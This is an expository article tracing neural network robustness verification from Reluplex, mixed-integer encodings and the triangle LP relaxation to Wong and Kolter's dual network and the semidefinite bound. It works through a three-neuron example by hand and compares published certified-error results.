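# From dual linear programs to CROWN: how neural network verification became a differentiable backward pass

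## The verification problem and its linear relaxation before November 2017

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a specified set. Interest in it grew after researchers found adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier that labelled the originals correctly mislabel them with high confidence. Researchers can test for this weakness by attacking the network, but a failed attack proves little because a better one may exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that new attacks have often broken defences that looked successful when first published.

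A proof closes that gap, but in 2017 the tools that could produce one ran search procedures on top of logic or linear-programming solvers, and they could take hours on a network of a few hundred neurons. Over the following year, four methods appeared that obtain a weaker but still valid proof from little more than matrix multiplication: a "dual network" in Wong and Kolter's *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018), a Lagrangian dual in Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues' *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018), and two algorithms called Fast-Lin and CROWN. Most of what these methods needed was already in print by the autumn of 2017, namely a way to state verification as a minimisation and a way to replace the nonlinear part of the network with linear bounds.

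### Verification as minimising a margin

The networks in question are feedforward ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and passes every entry of the result through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With z for the values entering the ReLUs (the pre-activations) and h for the values leaving them, layer i computes

z⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾, h⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = max(0, z⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾),

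where h⁽¹⁾ is the input x. The last layer has no ReLU, and its entries are the scores of the classes. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

The allowed inputs usually form a box around a given input x⁰, containing every x that differs from x⁰ by at most ε in each coordinate. This box is called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x⁰.

The margin against a rival class is the true class's score minus the rival's score. If the smallest margin over the whole ball is positive, that rival cannot outscore the true class anywhere in the ball, and if this holds for all rivals (nine in a ten-class problem), the prediction cannot change. Since the margin is a linear function of the scores, it can be computed by adding a linear layer with a single output to the network. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) uses this layer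 to reduce verification to finding the sign of a global minimum. When the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is an adversarial example.

For a purely linear function the minimum is a formula. To make a·x + b as small as possible inside the box, move each coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient, which gives

minimum = a·x⁰ + b − ε‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This ℓ1 norm is the dual norm of ℓ∞, meaning the norm that measures how far a linear function can move over an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. For example, x1 + x2 + 1 with both inputs in [−1, 1] ranges over 1 ± 2. Over a round (ℓ2) ball of radius 1 it would range over 1 ± √2, because the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. All of the difficulty in verification comes from the fact that a network is not linear.

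### A running example with three neurons

A very small network will do for working each method by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], so the ball has centre (0, 0) and radius 1. It has one hidden layer:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 3)

There are two rival classes, with margins

- margin A = h1 − h3 + 2.5
- margin B = h1 − h2 + 1.8

The dual-norm formula gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each pre-activation: [−1, 3] for h1, [−2, 2] for h2 and [1, 5] for h3. These bounds are exact, as they always are in the first hidden layer when the input set is a box, but bounds in deeper layers usually are not.

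The third neuron's input is always positive, so h3 is x1 + x2 + 3, and margin A equals h1 − (x1 + x2) − 0.5. Where h1 is on, the sum x1 + x2 cancels and the margin is 0.5. Where h1 is off, x1 + x2 is at most −1, so the margin is at least 0.5. The true minimum of margin A is therefore 0.5.

For margin B, lowering x2 can only lower h1 and raise h2, so the margin is smallest at x2 = −1. There it equals max(0, x1) − (x1 + 1) + 1.8, which is 0.8 for any x1 between 0 and 1 and larger for negative x1. The minimum of margin B is therefore 0.8. Neither rival can win, and a good verifier should be able to prove this.

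### Unstable neurons and exact search

Pre-activation bounds divide the neurons into stable and unstable ones. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and passes its input through unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs 0. The ReLU is linear in both cases, and Tjeng and colleagues call such neurons stable. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning some allowed inputs turn it on and others turn it off. In the running example, h3 is stable, and h1 and h2 are unstable.

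Fixing every unstable neuron as on or off makes the network linear. Finding the worst input with that on/off pattern is then a linear program (LP), the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. The problem is combinatorial because n unstable neurons can have up to 2ⁿ such patterns.

A general shortcut is also unlikely, because *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the decision problem is NP-complete. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, as a ReLU network. For three inputs that are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) equals 1 if any input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU works as an OR gate. With one such gate for each clause of a 3-SAT formula, an exact verifier can decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

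The worst case need not be typical, however, and Katz and colleagues designed their solver, Reluplex, to avoid checking most of the 2ⁿ patterns. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output h, and temporarily allows them to violate h = max(0, z). Simplex first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints. Reluplex then repairs the pairs that violate the ReLU equation. This may break some linear constraints again, so the solver alternates between the two kinds of repair. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a ReLU only after repairing that ReLU's pair five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off.

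They tested it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and only five inputs. Earlier dedicated tools had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, so this was a large advance. The running times still show the problem. For one test input, proving that no perturbation of size up to 0.01 changed the network's advice took 6 seconds. At size 0.1 the same proof took 14,560 seconds, about four hours. (A bigger ball leaves more neurons unstable, which is presumably most of the explanation.)

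Mixed-integer programming takes a different route to the same exact answer. A mixed-integer program is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable ReLU a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and a = 0 forces h = 0. A commercial solver can then search over the values of a. Cheng et al. and Lomuscio and Maganti had already published "big-M" encodings like this one. According to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), these remain the most widely used encodings for ReLU networks.

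The bounds l and u strongly affect how long verification takes. In one test on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for the small ball around each image. Verification took 3.5 seconds on average, and the solver explored about two search nodes per image. When they computed the bounds for the whole range of possible images, verification took 58 seconds and the solver explored about 650 nodes per image. This network was relatively easy to verify because it had been trained for provable robustness with Wong and Kolter's method.

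Reluplex and the mixed-integer verifiers are complete, meaning they decide every case given enough time. Under a time limit, they can leave some cases undecided, just as an incomplete verifier does. They are also meant to be sound, meaning they never certify a false property. Checking a thousand random inputs and declaring the network safe would be unsound, because an unchecked input might violate the property. The Reluplex procedure is sound in theory, but its implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

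### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic, or interval bound propagation (IBP), is at the opposite extreme from exact search. It carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron forward through the network. At a linear layer, the lower bound of each output is computed from the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights; the upper bound uses the reverse. A ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

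In the running example, the hidden neurons get the intervals [0, 3], [0, 2] and [1, 5]. IBP therefore gives a lower bound of 0 − 5 + 2.5 = −2.5 for margin A and 0 − 2 + 1.8 = −0.2 for margin B.

Both bounds are valid, but neither proves that its margin is safe, although both margins are. IBP is sound but incomplete, so it may fail to certify a property that holds. This happens because it does not track how neurons depend on each other. The bound of −2.5 combines h1 = 0, which requires x1 + x2 ≤ −1, with h3 = 5, which requires x1 + x2 = 2, and no input satisfies both conditions. The bound for margin B has a smaller error of the same kind, since h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where h1 equals 1.

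The damage compounds with depth. Wong and Kolter computed such layer-by-layer bounds for a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons. One output truly ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. The interval bounds put it between −11.68 and 13.47, which they reasonably call "essentially vacuous". (Researchers did later get good results by training networks so that their interval bounds come out tight.)

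### The triangle relaxation

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced the linear relaxation as a component of a solver called Planet. The relaxation is a middle ground between exact search and intervals, and the later methods build on it.

Take one unstable neuron with bounds l < 0 < u and plot its output h against its input z. The graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs at slope 1 to (u, u). That bend at the origin makes the graph non-convex, and no set of linear inequalities can describe it exactly. The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and three inequalities describe the triangle:

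- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last of these is the straight line through the two outer corners. Its slope, u/(u − l), lies between 0 and 1. The triangle is thickest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). This upper limit is 0.75 for h1 and 1 for h2. Tighter pre-activation bounds make the triangle thinner, and a stable neuron needs no triangle.

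Tjeng and colleagues remark that the mixed-integer encoding gives the same region if the variable a can take any value from 0 to 1. The constraint h ≤ u·a requires a ≥ h/u. Because l is negative, the constraint h ≤ z − l(1 − a) is loosest when a is as small as possible. Substituting a = h/u and solving for h gives the sloping line above.

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle makes all the constraints linear: the box of inputs, the layer equations, one equation for each stable neuron and three inequalities for each unstable one. Minimising the margin is now a linear program. The result is sound because every real run of the network still satisfies the constraints, so the relaxation can lower the minimum but never raise it. It is also incomplete, because the minimum may occur at a combination of values that the network never produces.

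For margin A, the LP makes h1 as small as possible, so h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 + 1). This is the true ReLU, so the relaxation is exact here and the LP optimum is 0.5. For margin B, the LP also makes h2 as large as possible, and the sloping line allows h2 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. The worst x2 is again −1, which leaves max(0, x1) − (x1 + 1)/2 + 0.8. This is smallest at x1 = 0, where it equals 0.3. At that input the real h2 is 1 and the relaxed h2 is 1.5, so the LP optimum is 0.5 below the true minimum of 0.8.

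| | True minimum | LP optimum | IBP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin A | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Margin B | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

So the LP proves both margins safe, even though its bound on one of them is loose. The proof for margin B depends on the sloping line. Reluplex also solves a relaxed problem during its search, but as Bunel and colleagues explain, its relaxation uses the constant upper bound h ≤ u where Planet uses the sloping one. With h2 ≤ 2 as the only upper bound on h2, the optimum for margin B drops to −0.2, which is no better than IBP.

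Planet uses the relaxation to prune a search. A satisfiability solver (a program that looks for true/false assignments satisfying a logical formula) fixes neurons as on or off one at a time. An LP containing triangles for the undecided neurons checks whether the choices so far are still possible. If they are not, Planet can discard every assignment that includes them. Planet gets the bounds l and u by running interval arithmetic, then tightens them with two LPs per neuron, one minimising its value and one maximising it. The new bounds give thinner triangles, and Planet can then solve the LPs again. Tightening can prove the property before any search begins, as in a toy case from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019).

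Ehlers's experiments suggest that the relaxation mattered more than the search around it. On 500 problems about predicting vehicle collisions, the commercial solver Gurobi was too slow to be practical on its own, but with Ehlers's linear constraints added to its input, it was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. Both tools were slow on images. For one handwritten 3, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing the pixels by up to 8%, with a border held fixed, could not make a small network classify it as a 4. At 12%, Planet reached its four-hour limit.

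### Too many linear programs, and a way to avoid solving them

Dropping the search and keeping only the relaxation still leaves many LPs to solve. A single LP is not hard by the standards of optimisation, but each input requires one for every rival class, plus two for every neuron whose bounds need tightening. The bounds l and u for a layer depend on the triangles in the layers before it, so they must be computed layer by layer.

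Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, later measured how much computation it takes to solve every LP to optimality for networks of modest size. Their experiments used a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years. Searching for the largest perturbation each method could certify required repeated runs per image, which limited that experiment to ten MNIST images.

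Training a network to be provably robust takes even more computation, because it requires computing the worst-case margin of each training example repeatedly, and every weight update changes all the constraints. With ten classes and 50,000 training images, one pass over the data requires 450,000 LPs for the margins, not counting the computation of pre-activation bounds. Wong and Kolter considered this intractable.

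Weak duality offers a way around this. Every linear program has a dual, which is another linear program with one variable for each constraint of the original. Any feasible values of these variables give a valid lower bound on the original minimum, even if they are not optimal. The optimal values give the minimum itself.

Margin A shows how this works. The triangle for h1 includes the constraints h1 ≥ z1 and h1 ≥ 0, where z1 = x1 + x2 + 1. Put a price λ on h1 ≥ z1 and a price 1 − λ on h1 ≥ 0, with λ between 0 and 1. (The prices must add up to 1, or h1 fails to cancel and the bound becomes useless.) Adding the priced constraints gives h1 ≥ λz1, and so

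margin A ≥ λ(x1 + x2 + 1) − (x1 + x2 + 3) + 2.5 = (λ − 1)(x1 + x2) + λ − 0.5.

The right-hand side is linear in the inputs, so the dual-norm formula gives its minimum over the box as 3λ − 2.5. With λ = 1 the bound is 0.5, the exact answer. With λ = 1/2 it is −1, which is valid but too loose to be useful. With λ = 0 it is −2.5, the same as IBP. Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, and computing it takes one line of arithmetic and no solver.

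A deep network has a dual variable for every constraint on every neuron, and the dual constraints link the variables in neighbouring layers. This makes it much less obvious how to find feasible values, let alone ones that give a tight bound. Wong and Kolter's dual network, first posted in November 2017, computes such values in a single backward pass.

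## Wong and Kolter's dual network, November 2017

Wong and Kolter choose the dual variables one layer at a time, starting at the output. This computation is nearly the same as backpropagation, the procedure that training software uses to compute gradients.

### Deriving the dual

The vector z⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the class scores, and the margin is c·z⁽ᵏ⁾, where c has a 1 for the true class, a −1 for the rival and zeros elsewhere. We take the pre-activation bounds l and u as given for now.

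Every constraint of the relaxed program gets a price. The layer equation z⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ gets a vector of prices ν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾, which may have either sign because the constraint is an equation. The three sides of an unstable neuron's triangle get prices that cannot be negative: p for h ≥ 0, q for h ≥ z, and r for the sloping line, in the form (u − l)h ≤ u(z − l). Adding the priced constraints to the margin gives

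c·z⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σ ν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾·(z⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ − W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾) + Σ [−ph + q(z − h) + r((u − l)h − uz + ul)],

where the second sum runs over the unstable neurons. If z and h satisfy the constraints, the first sum is zero and no bracket is positive, so the total is at most the margin.

Now minimise this total over all values of z and h, whether or not they satisfy the priced constraints. (Stable neurons keep h = z or h = 0, and the input stays in its box.) Minimising over more points can only lower the result, so it is still a valid lower bound on the margin. But a linear expression in a free variable has no minimum unless the variable's coefficient is zero. The prices must therefore make all these coefficients vanish. With ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾, the conditions are:

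- for the scores, ν⁽ᵏ⁾ = −c
- for a neuron that is always off, ν = 0
- for a neuron that is always on, ν = ν̂
- for an unstable neuron, (u − l)r − p − q = ν̂ and ν = ur − q

At an unstable neuron, ν̂ comes from the layer above, and the task is to find ν. There are two equations and four unknowns, which leaves some freedom. Wong and Kolter remove most of it by looking at what an optimal solution can be. At an optimum, a price can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. The sloping line touches the two lower sides of the triangle only at the outer corners, so apart from those corner cases r cannot be positive together with p or q. That leaves two possibilities:

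- If ν̂ is positive, then p = q = 0 and r = ν̂/(u − l), so ν = ν̂·u/(u − l).
- If ν̂ is negative, then r = 0 and p + q = |ν̂|, so ν = −q = αν̂, where α = q/(p + q) can be any number from 0 to 1.

By weak duality, any dual variables that satisfy all the dual constraints give a valid bound. These variables satisfy them, so the bound is sound even without the argument about corners.

Only constants and the input term remain. Each layer contributes −ν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾·b⁽ⁱ⁾. An unstable neuron with positive ν contributes rul, which equals lν. The input contributes −ν̂⁽¹⁾·x, and the dual-norm formula gives its minimum over the box. The sum is the objective in Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1:

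J = −Σ ν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾·b⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁰·ν̂⁽¹⁾ − ε‖ν̂⁽¹⁾‖₁ + Σ l·max(0, ν),

where the last sum again covers only the unstable neurons. According to the theorem, the dual of the relaxed program is the problem of maximising J over all the values α, each between 0 and 1. For a perturbation measured in another norm, only the ℓ1 norm in the third term changes, to the dual of that norm.

The dual network closely resembles backpropagation, which multiplies by the transposed weights at each linear layer, then by 1 or 0 at each ReLU, depending on whether the neuron is on for the current input. The dual network does the same, except that it multiplies by a fraction at unstable neurons. If every neuron were stable, the last term of J would disappear and the bound would be exact, because the network would be linear on the whole ball. Each unstable neuron with positive ν lowers the bound by |l|ν. In an earlier version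 of the paper, Wong and Kolter describe these as activations that "cheat" by lying on the upper side of the triangle.

### Why they fixed alpha

Wong and Kolter do not search for the best α. They set

α = u/(u − l)

at every unstable neuron. An unstable neuron then multiplies ν̂ by the same fraction whether ν̂ is positive or negative, so the whole backward pass becomes linear. Each layer of ReLUs turns into a diagonal matrix D with entries 0, 1 and u/(u − l), and the pass becomes a product of matrices. The same product serves every choice of c, which will matter when the bounds l and u have to be computed as well.

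They also motivate the choice in an appendix, using the conjugate of the relaxation, a function that gives the extreme value of a linear expression over the triangle. An unstable neuron contributes the minimum of νz − ν̂h over its triangle. A linear expression is smallest at a corner, and its values at the three corners are

- νl at (l, 0)
- 0 at (0, 0)
- u(ν − ν̂) at (u, u).

Setting ν = ν̂·u/(u − l) makes the values at the two outer corners equal. When ν̂ is positive, this is the best choice for the neuron's own term, because any other ν would lower one of the two values. But α matters only when ν̂ is negative. Both outer corners then have values of at least zero for every α between 0 and 1, so the neuron's own term is zero and α affects the bound only through the values passed back to earlier layers. The appendix therefore gives a reason for the fixed value but doesn't prove it is the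 best one. The fixed value is still practical, because it needs no inner optimisation and Wong and Kolter found the resulting bounds reasonably tight.

### The two margins by hand

In the running example, the bounds are [−1, 3] for h1 and [−2, 2] for h2, so the fractions are 3/4 and 1/2. The third neuron is always on, so its multiplier is 1. Margin B is h1 − h2 + 1.8. The backward pass starts with ν = −1 at the output. The output weights turn this into −1 for h1, 1 for h2 and 0 for h3. The hidden layer multiplies these values by 3/4, 1/2 and 1, and the first weight matrix maps the results to the two inputs.

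| | Margin B | Margin A |
|---|---|---|
| ν̂ at h1, h2, h3 | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| ν at h1, h2, h3 | −0.75, 0.5, 0 | −0.75, 0, 1 |
| ν̂ at x1, x2 | −0.25, −1.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Bias terms | 1.8 + 0.75 = 2.55 | 2.5 + 0.75 − 3 = 0.25 |
| Input box | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Unstable neurons | −2 × 0.5 = −1 | 0 |
| J | 0.05 | −0.25 |

The table omits the term x⁰·ν̂⁽¹⁾, which is zero because the ball is centred at (0, 0). The bound for margin B is positive, so the dual network certifies that this rival class cannot outscore the true class. It fails to certify margin A, even though that margin's true minimum is 0.5.

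Fixing α at 3/4 causes the whole shortfall from the LP optimum in both cases. If α is left free at h1, the bound is 3α − 2.5 for margin A, as in the earlier calculation with λ, and 0.3 − |α − 1/2| for margin B. The best α is 1 for margin A and 1/2 for margin B, and these values give the LP optima of 0.5 and 0.3.

### Computing the pre-activation bounds

The dual network can also compute l and u, which have been taken as given so far, because J bounds any linear function of a layer's pre-activations, not only a margin. If c selects a single neuron, J is a lower bound on that neuron's pre-activation. Running the pass with −c and flipping the sign of J gives an upper bound.

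Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 does this for one layer after another. For the first hidden layer, it applies the dual-norm formula to each row of the weight matrix. It then sorts the neurons of that layer into off, on and unstable, forms the diagonal matrix D, and multiplies by D and by the next weight matrix. The result is a set of coefficients for each neuron in the next layer: a vector a for its dependence on the inputs, and a number aⱼ for its dependence on each earlier unstable neuron j. If m is the value that these linear expressions give at the centre of the ball, the bounds for the new neuron are

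lower = m − ε‖a‖₁ + Σ lⱼ·max(0, −aⱼ)

upper = m + ε‖a‖₁ − Σ lⱼ·max(0, aⱼ).

The algorithm uses these bounds to classify the new layer's neurons, updates the stored coefficients and moves on.

Suppose margin B were the input of a further ReLU. Its coefficients on x1 and x2 are 0.25 and 1.25, and its value m is 2.55. The coefficients on h1 and h2 are 0.75 and −0.5. The lower bound is 2.55 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.05, as before, and the upper bound is 2.55 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 4.8. Both bounds are positive, so the new neuron would be stable. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of −0.2 and 4.8 for the same value, which would leave the neuron unstable and add another triangle to the relaxation.

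Most of the method's computation goes into the bounds. Their formulas take absolute values and positive parts of individual coefficients. These operations are not linear, so the algorithm must compute every coefficient explicitly. For the vectors a, it passes an identity matrix through the network, with one column per input dimension, which means 784 columns for a 784-pixel MNIST image. For the numbers aⱼ, it needs one more pass for every unstable neuron, starting from that neuron's layer. Once the bounds are available, the algorithm needs only one backward pass per rival class for the margins.

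Wong and Kolter call this "admittedly the poorest-scaling aspect" of their approach. They considered it completely infeasible for ImageNet, a standard collection of much larger photographs, without a way to shrink the problem, such as narrower early layers or random projections. Still, the cost grows with the number of inputs and unstable neurons, not with the number of on/off patterns, so they expected the method to have a better chance on large networks than exact search.

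### Training against the bound

A fast bound makes it possible to train a network to have good certificates. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network does on a training example. Robust training would reduce the largest loss in the ball around each example, but finding that maximum is as hard as verification. Wong and Kolter's Theorem 2 gives an upper bound on the maximum.

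The theorem covers losses that meet two conditions. Adding the same number to every class score must leave the loss unchanged, and the loss must rise when a rival's score rises relative to the true class. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets both. For one example it equals

log(1 + Σ exp(−margin against rival j)),

with the sum running over the rivals. Replacing each margin by its lower bound Jⱼ can only increase this number. In general form, the theorem is

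max L(f(x), y) ≤ L(−J, y),

where the maximum runs over the ball, f(x) is the vector of scores, y is the true class, and J is now a vector with one bound for each class. The entry for the true class is always zero. Wong and Kolter call the right-hand side the robust loss.

In the running example, the bounds of −0.25 and 0.05 give a robust loss of log(1 + e^0.25 + e^−0.05), about 1.17. The true worst-case loss is about 0.72, reached at points such as (0.5, −1), where both margins are at their minimum. In other networks, different rivals may have different worst-case inputs. The robust loss then has a second source of slack, because it combines the worst case for each rival as if one input could produce them all.

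Standard software can differentiate the robust loss with respect to the weights. The backward pass consists of matrix products, and J adds only absolute values and maxima, whose kinks cause no more trouble than the ReLU's. The fractions u/(u − l) also depend on the weights through l and u, but Algorithm 1 computes these bounds with the same kinds of operations, so the gradient can pass through them too. Training can then lower the robust loss either by increasing the margins or by shifting the pre-activation bounds so that fewer neurons are unstable and the triangles are thinner. An exact LP solver inside the training loop would have made the bound harder to differentiate with respect to the weights.

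Training is still a non-convex problem and is not guaranteed to find the best weights. This does not affect soundness, because J is a valid bound for any weights.

The same computation can be used at test time, when the true class is unknown, by computing the bounds for the class that the network predicts. If all of them are positive, no input within ε gets a different prediction, so a perturbation of up to that size cannot have changed the prediction. Flagging every other input catches all adversarial examples of size up to ε, but also raises some false alarms. Wong and Kolter also used the computation with Newton's method to find each input's certified radius, the largest ε at which a certificate exists, in five or six steps.

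### What the experiments showed

The main experiment used MNIST with ε = 0.1, on a network with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 channels, a fully connected layer of 100 neurons and an output layer of 10. Wong and Kolter trained one copy in the usual way and another on the robust loss. They attacked both with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and projects back onto the ε-ball after any step that leaves it.

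They repeated the comparison on three other datasets. Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, and SVHN has photographs of house numbers. They used the MNIST architecture for both. HAR contains smartphone measurements of human activities, for which they used a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The last column of the table gives the certified error, which they call the robust error bound.

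| Dataset | ε | Training | Clean error | FGSM error | PGD error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Standard | 1.07% | 50.01% | 81.68% | 100% |
| | | Robust | 1.80% | 3.93% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Standard | 9.36% | 77.98% | 81.85% | 100% |
| | | Robust | 21.73% | 31.25% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | Standard | 4.95% | 60.57% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
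| | | Robust | 7.80% | 21.49% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Standard | 16.01% | 62.21% | 83.43% | 100% |
| | | Robust | 20.38% | 33.28% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error and a certificate gives an upper bound, so the gap between them shows how much remains unknown. For the robust MNIST network, the true worst-case error is between 4.11% and 5.82%. The standard network's upper bound of 100% is harder to interpret. PGD succeeded on 81.68% of the test images, and no sound method could have certified those. The bound can therefore be loose only on the other 18%, and a stronger attack might also have succeeded on some of them.

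Robust training reduced clean accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but it more than doubled the clean error on Fashion-MNIST. Wong and Kolter saw no overfitting on Fashion-MNIST and suspected that the network was too small for the task. They reached a similar conclusion for SVHN, where the certified error was still around 40% even though ε was ten times smaller than on MNIST. The exact SVHN figures are uncertain because they report a certified error of 40.67% and a PGD error of 33.74% in their table, but 42.09% and 34.52% in their text.

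On MNIST, images that the standard network classified correctly typically had a certified radius of about 0.007. Robust training with ε = 0.1 raised the typical radius to about 0.1.

Training the robust MNIST network for 100 epochs (passes over the training data) took about five hours on one Titan X graphics card. Wong and Kolter estimated that this was between two and three orders of magnitude more than ordinary training. In an earlier version of the paper, the certified error was 8.4% after 20 epochs, which took ten hours. These networks were small even for 2018. Wong and Kolter claimed that theirs was by far the largest provably verified network they knew of, but they did not claim competitive clean accuracy.

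### How tight the bound was

Both the triangle relaxation and the fixed α can loosen the bound, the latter by leaving J below the LP optimum. Wong and Kolter examined the effect of fixing α by solving the linear programs exactly and comparing the results with J on a network with random weights, one after standard training, and one after robust training. J was extremely close to the LP optimum on the robustly trained network and much less close on the other two.

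For the total loss, Wong and Kolter trained HAR networks with several values of ε and compared the certified error with the error under FGSM. At ε = 0.05, the certified error was 22.80% and the FGSM error was 22.20%. At ε = 0.25, they were 64.47% and 64.24%. So the bound stayed tight as the ball grew, whereas on random networks it became looser. The result at ε = 1 should count for little, because the certified, FGSM and clean errors were all 81.80%. This suggests that the network had more or less stopped responding to its input, which would make a certificate easy to obtain but useless.

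The bound's tightness thus comes largely from training. Gradient descent searches for weights that make this particular bound small, and it can reach some networks on which the relaxation loses very little. This helps anyone who can choose the training method, but not someone verifying a network that others have already trained.

### The concurrent semidefinite bound

A few days before Wong and Kolter posted their first version, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang at Stanford released a different certificate that could also be used in training. Their paper, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), bounds the network's gradient instead of relaxing each neuron. The method covers networks with one hidden layer.

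A margin cannot fall by more than ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient anywhere in the ball. With one hidden layer, the gradient is a sum of terms vⱼsⱼwⱼ, where wⱼ holds the weights into neuron j, vⱼ is the weight out of it, and sⱼ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Raghunathan and colleagues let every sⱼ take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the input. The largest ℓ1 norm is then the maximum of

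Σ vⱼsⱼ(t·wⱼ)

over all such sⱼ and all vectors t with entries between −1 and 1. Because the unknowns s and t multiply each other, this is not a convex problem. It resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. A well-known relaxation of MAXCUT replaces each unknown number by a vector of length at most 1 and each product by a dot product. This gives a semidefinite program, which is convex.

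The dual again makes training practical, because evaluating its bound mainly requires computing the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Raghunathan and colleagues updated the dual variables together with the weights, which avoided solving a semidefinite program during training. Their gradient bound does not depend on the input, so one computation for each pair of classes covers the whole dataset, while the dual network needs new bounds for every image.

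The running example has one hidden layer, so both methods apply to it. At the centre of the ball, margin B is 2.8. Its gradient is s1(1, 1) − s2(1, −1), whose ℓ1 norm is at most 2, and subtracting 2 from 2.8 would give the exact minimum of 0.8. The semidefinite relaxation raises the 2 to 1 + √2, so its bound is about 0.39, which is still better than the dual network's 0.05 and the LP optimum of 0.3. The dual network does better on margin A. That margin is 0.5 at the centre and its gradient is (s1 − s3)(1, 1), with a norm of up to 2, so the semidefinite bound is −1.5 against the dual network's −0.25. The gradient is this steep only where h1 is off, but the semidefinite bound uses the same norm throughout the ball.

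On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to a clean error of 4.2% and a certified error of 35%. Wong and Kolter's certified error was far lower, at 5.82%, but much of the difference comes from their deeper convolutional network. For a fairer comparison, Wong and Kolter trained a network with the same 500-neuron architecture and gave it to Raghunathan and colleagues, who computed both bounds on both networks.

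| Network | PGD error | Semidefinite bound | Dual network bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the robust loss | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each method gave a useful certificate only for the network trained with it. Both groups called the two bounds complementary and suggested combining them. Wong and Kolter added that on these smaller networks their approach had a lower certified error but a higher clean error.

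Later the same year, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explained this in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, which examined networks of both kinds again. On a typical input, the perturbation could switch only 20% of the hidden neurons on or off in the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, but 75% of those in the network trained on the gradient bound. The triangle relaxation is too loose when so many neurons are unstable. Even solving the linear programs exactly left 97% of the test images uncertified on the second network, so a better choice of α could hardly have helped the dual bound there.

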